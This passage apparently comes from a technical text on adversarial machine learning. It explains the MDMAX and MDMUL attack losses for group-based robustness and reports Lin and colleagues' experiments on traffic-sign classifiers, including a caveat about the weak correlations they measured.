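The MDMAX loss is the smallest shortfall on the list, so the attack always targets the listed class closest to success, here "stop". The MDMUL loss is the sum of the logarithms of all the shortfalls. A logarithm changes fastest near zero, so MDMUL gives the most weight to classes close to success but still counts the rest.

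In Lin and colleagues' tests, attacks with these losses found nearly as many errors as trying every listed class, with the computation divided by the number of listed classes. They succeeded up to 15 times as often as an equally fast attack on one random class from the list. The losses can still fail in the ways the theory section describes. MDMAX, like the margin loss, can steer the attack toward a leading class that is out of reach, and MDMUL, like cross-entropy, adds up directions that may partly cancel.

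To see whether group-based robustness adds information to the usual scores, Lin and colleagues trained 1,200 traffic-sign networks, with 100 random initializations for each combination of six architectures and two measures of perturbation size. Within every combination, group-based robustness correlated only weakly (between −0.4 and 0.4) with ordinary accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness. Two networks with nearly equal scores on the usual tests could therefore differ a lot in how often an attacker can make a car brake.

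The networks within each combination differed only in their random starting weights, so most of their usual scores were close together. Correlations tend to be weak when one quantity barely varies. A comparison across different training methods, where untargeted robustness can differ by tens of points, might well show a stronger correlation.
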